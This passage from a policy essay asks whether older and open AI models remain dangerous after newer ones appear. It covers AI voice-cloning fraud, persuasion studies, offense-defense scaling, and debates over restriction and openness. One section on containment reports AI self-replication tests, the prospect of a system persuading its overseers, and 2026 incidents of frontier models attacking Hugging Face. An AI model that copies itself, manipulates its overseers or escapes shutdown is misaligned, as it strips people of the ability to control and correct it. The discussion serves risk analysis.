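A voice-cloning program takes a recording of someone speaking and produces new speech in the same voice. A criminal can use it to phone a woman, sound like her grandson and ask for bail money. The program only has to be good enough to convince her, and the release of a better one doesn't protect her.

Cheap programs may already be good enough for fraud and persuasion. Puri cites an experiment in which listeners recognised only about 60 per cent of synthetic clips as fake, although the programs that made them were tiny by today's standards. He also estimates the computing power needed for several campaigns modelled on real cases, including voice-cloning fraud and disinformation. Ten older graphics processors, costing a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, would exceed his highest estimate for any of them. He assumes that fairly small models can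 do the work, which nobody has fully proven.

Criminals also need people to talk to the victims and a way to collect the money. According to the FBI, criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. A cheap chat model could do much of that talking, so it could increase the number of scams attempted even if each attempt were no more convincing.

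The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion that victims reported in total.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
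| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

*Losses reported to the FBI in 2025. In business email compromise, a criminal impersonates a manager or supplier to redirect a payment.*

The true share could be higher or lower. The FBI takes the gap between the two investment figures as evidence that many victims don't realise AI was involved, but the gap could also mean that many scammers didn't use it. Even when a victim mentions AI, the fraud might have worked without it.

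The yearly totals show no obvious jump caused by AI. Reported losses grew by 64 per cent in 2021 and 49 per cent in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They grew by 21, 33 and 26 per cent in the next three years. The last two increases were the largest in dollars, but an AI contribution of a few per cent would be hard to see among so many other causes.

People can defend themselves against a cloned voice without recognising it. A grandmother can hang up and call her grandson's usual number, or ask for a password the family agreed on. A company can require a second person to approve large transfers. These precautions work equally well against old and new programs. Detection software needs regular updates, since a program that spots this year's fakes may miss next year's. An old cloning program should therefore become less useful against a bank that keeps its detector up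 to date, but should remain as useful against a relative who takes no precautions.

Scams that clone a relative's voice are the best-known AI fraud, but they account for little of the recorded losses. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, and the FBI does not say how many of these involved a cloned voice. Investment scams cost far more, and calling back doesn't help a victim who has spent weeks getting to know the scammer. About $659 million of the AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency, and cryptocurrency payments are hard to reverse. But the FBI says one operation against these scams has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024.

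Not everyone will take the precautions. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, about 39 per cent. An old program therefore stays dangerous to anyone who doesn't take them. In this respect AI fraud resembles fentanyl, though it is smaller in scale and less deadly.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

A fake investment adviser has to persuade the victim, and AI models have become very good at changing people's minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled people in four experiments, run mainly by researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford. The analysis covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

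In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. Each effect below is the change in agreement compared with that group.

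| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them reviewed their earlier conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still won, and no individual debater's estimated effect was as large as the AI's average.

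Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Older models can also write quickly, so they may keep much of this advantage over people.

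The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Much of this persuasion wore off. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A campaign would have to repeat its conversations or hold them shortly before a vote. It would also have to find willing listeners, since the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and few people outside a paid study would discuss policy with a stranger for that long.

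### Whether smaller and older models persuade as well

For single written messages, small models seem to be nearly as persuasive as large ones. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested political messages written by 24 models and by people on almost 26,000 Americans, some of whom saw no message. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best available. The larger models' small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. The best models already did both perfectly, so there was little room to improve.

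Conversation gives a better model more opportunities to use its ability. In 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that training a model with ten times as much compute made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after pretraining.

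The researchers also made a model with only 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, which was much larger. At each turn, the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. The result shows that extra work after release can make a small model more persuasive, but it doesn't show that someone with only small models could do the same, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o.

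Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, give the best evidence that newer models are more persuasive than older ones. They tested models from 2025 on more than 19,000 people. On one immigration issue, the chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier study had found no significant difference between AI and campaign advertising. Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general ability have made AI more persuasive.

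But they did not test the old and new models side by side, and general ability did not reliably predict how persuasive a model was. Grok 4 scored well on difficult academic questions but was usually the least persuasive model. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between three generations and families of models, but it compared only a dozen results, too few to rule out a difference.

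The remaining gap may matter less than how many people a campaign can reach. Suppose a frontier model shifts each listener's views by 13 points and a cheap one by 9. A campaign using the cheap model could produce the same total change by holding 44 per cent more conversations, which might cost less if computing were the main expense. But attention is usually scarce in politics, so the campaign may not find the extra listeners.

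### Rival persuaders and audiences that learn

Persuasion looks like an absolute hazard when someone hears from only one side. A lonely person talking to a fraudster or an extremist recruiter gets no protection from a better model on somebody else's computer. In an election, rival campaigns can answer each other, and if both reached the same voters with equally persuasive models, their effects might largely cancel out. A campaign with an older model would be at a disadvantage, but having fewer volunteers or less advertising might hurt it more.

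Audiences might also learn to resist persuasion, which would make both old and new models less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. When participants saw no notice about the chatbot, it shifted their views by 12.6 points. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no meaningful difference, which isn't surprising, because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including an order to hide its purpose, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

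Weaker warnings have had less effect. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that telling people an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a "Sponsored" label and a briefing lowered the share of people who chose a promoted product from about 61 to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the AI's actual instructions may put people on their guard when a general warning doesn't. But someone running a secret campaign on a downloaded model won't show anyone the instructions, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may start to overlook such notices once they become common.

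So far, the evidence that persuasion fades within months is better than the evidence that people become harder to persuade. Cheap models will probably remain useful to persuaders for years, though each conversation does little lasting harm unless the listener acts on it quickly, for example by voting or sending money.

### Whether stronger AI would contain an uncontrolled system

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also warn that an AI system with the wrong goals could use persuasion on the people who are supposed to check it. A system is outside human control if it keeps acting in ways its operators don't want and nobody can correct it or shut it down. This could happen by accident or because someone deliberately set the system loose.

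There is a good argument that the danger from an AI system outside human control depends mostly on how capable it is compared with the AI and people opposing it. Unlike a bomb, which needs nothing more once it has gone off, an AI system needs processors and electricity for as long as it runs. The owner of those processors can switch them off. If the system pays for them, it has to earn or steal money in competition with people and newer AI. If the model is already public, defenders can study an identical copy to learn how it behaves. The first system with a given level of ability might surprise everyone, but an equally capable one three years later would face stronger AI, and governments and companies that had learned from earlier cases.

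The defenders wouldn't have to find every copy at once. They could contain the system by keeping the average number of further copies each copy makes before someone shuts it down below one. If that average were 0.8, a single original would lead to about five copies in all, counting the original, before they died out. If it were 1.2, there would be about 38 new copies in the twentieth round, and the number would keep growing.

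Early evaluations of whether AI systems could copy themselves were somewhat reassuring. They usually tested the separate skills a system would need, and found that models lacked the planning and persistence for some of them. Tests by AISI in 2025 found that leading models could do many of the steps in simple settings but still struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would keep running reliably. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested the whole task and reports that existing systems could already do it.

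It is much easier for an AI system to copy itself in a test than to keep its copies running while people try to remove them. But older models can still copy themselves after newer ones appear, so the outcome depends on how quickly defenders notice.

Owners of neglected computers may hardly notice an AI system running on them. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm, a program that spread by itself, infected machines in about 150 countries through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. The best defences could already stop the worm, but many owners had not installed the fix. A capable AI model needs far more memory and processing power than a worm, which rules out most forgotten office computers, but more of them will become usable as smaller models improve.

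An uncontrolled system might also improve itself. With enough data and computing power, it might make gains like those Z.ai got from further training. The leading developers have far more of both, so the system would probably keep falling behind them. It could still reach a dangerous level, just as the individual in the earlier example gets capability X without catching up with the laboratory.

The serious incidents of 2026 involved frontier systems, such as the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July. This supports the view that the newest systems are the most dangerous when they get out of control. It is weaker evidence that older systems are safe, because misbehavior by a downloaded model is harder to detect, as is criminal misuse of one. The incidents also expose a weakness in the argument for containment, which relies on the strongest AI systems to restrain weaker ones. People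 can't count on those systems for protection if they can't reliably control them.

Even reliable containment takes time, and some harm can't be reversed. A weak system that stole money or shut down a company's computers might do limited damage before someone stopped it. But if it had helped someone release a contagious disease, the disease would keep spreading even after every copy of the system was gone.

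## Whether newer AI can protect against older AI

Nobody can recall the older models already in circulation, but newer models might make them harmless. Programmers, for example, use newer models to find and fix software flaws before attackers find them with older ones. Toner has heard people suggest that scientists could similarly use a newer model to develop vaccines against viruses engineered with an older one.

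The argument needs four premises:

1. Defenders have better models than attackers.
2. Better models improve defence against the kind of attack in question.
3. The defences are in place before attackers get the older capability.
4. The attacks that still succeed do tolerable harm.

If all four conditions hold, older AI stops being a serious danger, even though the old models work as well as ever. Meeting one condition well can partly make up for falling short on another. For example, a delay in defences matters less when each attack does little harm.

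### Whether defenders will have better models

The developers that spend the most usually reach a new capability first, and they can choose who uses it. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a head start, and Just Security describes a similar OpenAI programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

The same head start may also give a larger advantage than it used to. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the AI policy institute IAPS, says the British government thinks AI hacking capability now doubles every four months, down from every eight. The briefing puts Chinese models seven months behind American ones. At the newer pace, a seven-month lead means about 3.4 times the capability, up from about 1.8 times at the older pace.

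But attackers can get frontier models too. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. It adds that Chinese companies have caught up partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

Controls can also take the better model away from defenders. In June 2026, Amazon told senior White House officials about a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the White House then imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule too complex to comply with and withdrew both products for all users, including defenders.

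These cases weaken the argument less than they seem to. Someone who steals a frontier model is dangerous, but that danger comes from new AI. Not every defender needs the better model, since one company can use it to repair a program that millions of others run. The premise is weakest where each organisation has to do its own defensive work. A hospital with custom-built software may have nobody to run any model on it, while an attacker can use last year's best model.

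### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

Suppose defenders do have better models. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied whether attackers or defenders gain when both invest more. Investment here can mean money, soldiers or the ability to find flaws in software, so better AI counts as investment by whoever uses it.

They start with a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall does little good because an invader can go round it, so a complete wall is far more than twice as useful. In 1940, German forces avoided France's main fortifications, the Maginot Line, by attacking through Belgium, where the line did not extend.

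Flaws in software follow a similar pattern. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which an attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, and the chance of that is (*N* − *D*)/*N*. As long as neither side has found all the flaws, the expected number the attacker can use is

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

The table applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws.

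| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds equally many | Usable flaws if the attacker always finds 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 80 | 16 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column shows the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort on both sides mostly helps the attacker. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, the attacker has fewer and fewer left to use. A defender with a better model would do better at every stage, but the danger could still rise before it fell.

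The right-hand column is closer to the case of older AI. An attacker whose ability never improves loses ground from the start. But in practice the attacker's total won't stay at 10, because attackers can run an old model more often as it gets cheaper. The real outcome is probably somewhere between the two columns.

Much also depends on whether both sides find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their basic model that the two searches are unrelated, but show that more overlap favours the defender. If a better model found everything a weaker one could, a defender who had found 30 flaws would leave the attacker in the right-hand column with none, instead of seven. In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) treats whether a better model would do so as an open question. Weaker human researchers sometimes find flaws that stronger ones have missed.

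The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that defenders could eventually find them all. Withers doubts this for complex software, which he thinks has a practically inexhaustible supply of flaws. With 10,000 flaws instead of 100, an attacker and a defender who each found 100 would leave the attacker with 99 usable ones. If both became ten times better, the attacker would have 900. Defenders would have to improve enormously, or write much simpler software, before equal improvements on both sides began to leave attackers with fewer usable flaws.

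### Where defenders can't cover everything

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this rise and fall. First, a defender who fully covers a point of attack can stop an attack there. Second, with enough investment, the defender can cover every point. Third, until then, the attacker can find gaps. Fourth, an attack fails if it fails at every point.

They think missile attacks on a ship probably don't meet the condition about covering every point. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. About 20 of 100 missiles get through, and about 200 of 1,000. The ship can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. The attacker therefore keeps benefiting as both sides grow.

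Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogen attacks and hacking by deceiving people for later work. Their conditions suggest biology is closer to the missile case. Vaccines can't protect everybody against every possible pathogen, though cleaner indoor air would come closer to full coverage. Banks can check every large payment they handle for fraud, but nobody can check every private conversation.

Even where full coverage is possible, it may cost too much. Withers points out that the best AI systems increasingly need a lot of computing power each time they run. Suppose a company has 2,000 programs and a thorough check of each costs $500. Checking them all once costs $1 million, and the company has to repeat the checks as the programs change. An attacker can pick ten promising programs and check them for $5,000.

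This objection is weaker against older AI, because a defender can match it without the most expensive model. Withers notes that the price of a given capability has fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the company could wait a year and run the same check for about $100,000, but it would risk an attack in the meantime. The makers of widely used programs can also check them once for all their customers.

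Withers thinks AI will tend to favour defenders slightly, but warns that this could change. He gives more space to the reasons for a reversal because a reversal would be so harmful, and doesn't claim that the evidence for it is stronger.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Even with better models, defenders need time to put defences in place. Toner's adaptation buffer begins when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when models with that capability are widely available.

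Much of the work doesn't require AI. Toner, who says she isn't an expert in either field, suggests preparing the operators of essential services for AI-assisted attacks, planning how the economy would recover from a major one, and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. She also wants developers to build each new hacking capability into widely used defensive software before attackers get it.

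Both of her ways of gaining time lengthen the buffer. Delaying wide release makes it end later, and forecasting makes it start earlier. Forecasting has worked fairly well for some skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a prediction from early 2025 that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent within roughly a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80 per cent, and Mythos later scored 93 per cent. Predicting when others will catch up is harder. SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, was available to download in less than five months.

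Suppose the usual lag is six months, and that a defence takes two months to deploy if it is an update to a popular program but three years if it requires replacing the control equipment in a national power grid.

| What people do | Two-month defence | Three-year defence |
|---|---|---|
| Start when the capability reaches the frontier | 4 months early | 30 months late |
| Also delay wide release by six months | 10 months early | 24 months late |
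| Forecast the capability a year ahead, with no delay | 16 months early | 18 months late |
| Forecast it a year ahead and delay release by six months | 22 months early | 12 months late |

*Times are relative to the moment attackers get the capability.*

The quick defence is ready in every case, so delaying the model's release would add little, provided the work starts on time. The slow defence is late in every case, but starting early and delaying the release still help. If attackers had a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent over 30 months and 10 per cent over 12 months.

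Unfinished defences can also pile up. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every six months, and each needs its own defence that takes three years to build. If work on each defence starts only when the capability reaches the frontier, attackers will eventually have five capabilities at any time whose defences are unfinished. If a single defence worked against all of them, there would be only one such delay.

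Aspen Digital concludes that, since Mythos Preview, newer models have made it much faster to find flaws but have not led to faster repairs. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. Withers explains that defenders may hesitate to automate repairs because a bad fix can shut down their own business, whereas an attacker loses little from a failed attempt. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

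Governments can avoid some of this delay by starting slow projects before anyone knows exactly which model will make them necessary, but they don't always do so. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, yet the new American rules on screening synthetic DNA don't take full effect until October 2027.

Toner warns that the buffer may be too short. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She also limits the idea to misuse by people. She is less confident that adaptation would work against machines more capable than humans, because societies have often adapted to dangerous tools but have no experience with such machines.

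### Whether people can live with the attacks that succeed

Some attacks will succeed even if the defences are good and arrive on time. Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make employees' contact details harder to find, so fewer emails reach them (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise the emails and let only a few people open sensitive files (defence). It can also put misleading documents among the real ones, so a thief who gets in learns less (remedy).

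Remedies make many successful attacks bearable. A hospital with backup power can keep treating patients during a blackout, and a city that has practised restarting its grid can end the blackout sooner. Compensation can spread the cost of an attack that would otherwise ruin its victim.

These measures help less when the damage is large or permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how hackers might burn out the large transformers in a power grid, which can take years to replace. It also discusses the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American attempt during the Cold War to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which never came close to stopping them all. Blocking 99 per cent of deceptive emails would be an excellent result for a company, but a shield that blocked 99 per cent of 1,000 nuclear warheads would still let ten through.

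The best reply is that such disasters may stay very rare because they also require materials, skill and someone willing to act. That may well be right, but then much of the protection comes from the scarcity of those things, and less of it from newer AI.

### Restricting access

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect defenders to win in the fields that worry them most. They would let a technology spread freely if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attack but does only local harm, they think the choice is debatable. They think AI often favours attackers in biology, where a disease can spread faster than scientists can develop a cure, and in essential services, where operators may leave software unpatched for years. They accept that frequently updated programs such as Chrome are safer. In the terms used here, they treat biology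 and neglected infrastructure as absolute hazards.

They want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states by protecting model weights from theft, building safeguards into the models, and controlling advanced chips as governments control enriched uranium. Companies that sell such chips would need a licence naming each buyer and would have to report later transfers. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said. The chips could also estimate their location from signal delays and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country.

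In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nuclear controls were enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is very hard to get around. They see no equivalent for AI, because the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the most advanced systems within months. Even with the uranium bottleneck, nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

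Chips are physical too, so the dispute is partly about how many of them a dangerous capability will need. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train models and their performance. That is a good reason to expect frontier models to need many chips, but it doesn't show that a fixed capability will keep needing as many as it does today. If a capability needed 10,000 chips to train and that number fell sixfold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, eight would be enough after four years. Anyone who downloads the finished model doesn't need to train it.

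Restrictions can therefore delay the spread of a capability, but they probably can't prevent it. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a warning. Uren takes it to mean that the agencies accept that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking AI away from malicious users.

### Adaptation and resilience

Toner, like Bernardi and colleagues, supports some restriction, mainly to gain time. Bernardi and colleagues note that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used for GPT-3, a frontier system four years earlier. Rules aimed at a fixed capability might eventually apply to private citizens. Restrictions also block useful work, because a model without information about viruses can't help medical students any more than it can help terrorists.

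Instead, they recommend a cycle in which governments and researchers identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and measure whether it worked. Resilience is their term for a society's capacity to do this. Their approach assumes that most dangers will shrink if people prepare for them, and so are at least partly relative hazards. They acknowledge that the approach would work poorly if one failure did permanent damage before anyone could respond.

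Kapoor and Narayanan are more suspicious of restriction, which they call brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. They argue that to make restriction last, governments would need to license models and limit what researchers publish and perhaps where they travel. They would rather spread defences, such as controls on the materials and equipment an attacker needs, across many institutions. But they accept that modest measures, such as testing models before release, can give defenders time.

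They admit that resilience, their own proposal, would be hard to achieve because it needs many government agencies, companies and local services to cooperate, and the American government has been bad at organising this. Regulating a few AI companies is easier than protecting thousands of schools and hospitals.

### Openness

Supporters of open-weight models think that wide access also helps the people under attack. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending confidential data to an AI company, and can keep using it if the company or a government withdraws the best closed model. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 during the July attack. Supporters assume that defenders gain at least as much as attackers from a model that both can use.

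Concern about who controls AI is another reason for openness. The Stimson Center's article warns that the response to Mythos could concentrate that control. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it switched users who seemed to be trying to distil it to a weaker model without telling them. Researchers complained that this would hamper open research, and the company apologised and made the safeguard visible.

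The economic case for open-weight AI is plausible but indirect. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run, but found little evidence on open-weight AI specifically. They favour a middle course: developers would publish a model's weights only after showing that they can manage its risks. They also warn that users can accidentally weaken a downloaded model's safeguards, for example by training it further for a harmless purpose.

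### Disagreements about facts and values

Much of the disagreement is about facts that better evidence could settle. Researchers can measure whether stronger models find nearly all the flaws that weaker ones do, how quickly organisations install fixes, and how long a capability takes to spread. They can also test how much AI helps novices in a laboratory. Evidence that defenders gained more than attackers would favour openness. The case for restrictions would be stronger if evidence showed that they delayed a capability by several years.

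Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose that holding back a model for a year would reduce the chance of a disaster that killed a million people by one in 10,000, but would also delay a medical discovery that would have saved 200 lives. On average, waiting would save 100 lives and lose 200. Someone who counts only expected deaths would publish the model, but someone who thinks societies should take special care to avoid catastrophes might wait.

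People also disagree about who should bear the burden of caution. Kapoor and Narayanan object to limiting the freedom of companies and researchers who have done nothing wrong, especially before anyone has shown that the harm is real. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more that the first proof of harm could be a catastrophe. Those who fear concentrated power might accept some extra danger to keep a few companies or governments from controlling the best AI.

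Toner suspects that some of the dispute comes from poor communication. When she questions supporters of restriction, many tell her they want a delay of only a year or two, and that they worry at least as much about AI escaping human control as about terrorists. Their view is fairly close to her own. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, seem to want lasting restrictions.

### If a harm proved to be like a bomb

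Each side would have to give something up if researchers found that a downloadable model could guide an ordinary person through making a weapon that killed millions, that the materials were easy to get, and that no good defence was in sight.

Hendrycks and colleagues would be right about the danger, but would have to concede that their remedy couldn't contain it for long. Chip controls would do nothing about copies that people already had, and each year they would do less to stop others from training a similar model. Supporters of restriction would need to work much harder to make the materials scarce and to find a defence, however long that took.

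Toner and Bernardi and colleagues would have to accept that delay is of limited use when there is no defence people can build in the meantime. They would probably need to support much longer delays for the next model of this kind, even if this seriously disadvantaged legitimate users. Kapoor and Narayanan would face a similar problem, because a society that can't survive its first failure can't learn from it. They already accept that precaution is sometimes justified, and it clearly would be here. They could still argue that guarding the materials would work better than guarding the model.

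Advocates of openness would have to give up the claim that wide access protects people, at least for this capability, because a defender's copy of the model wouldn't help against the weapon. They could still support publishing other models, or versions trained without the dangerous knowledge if tests showed that users couldn't easily restore that knowledge.
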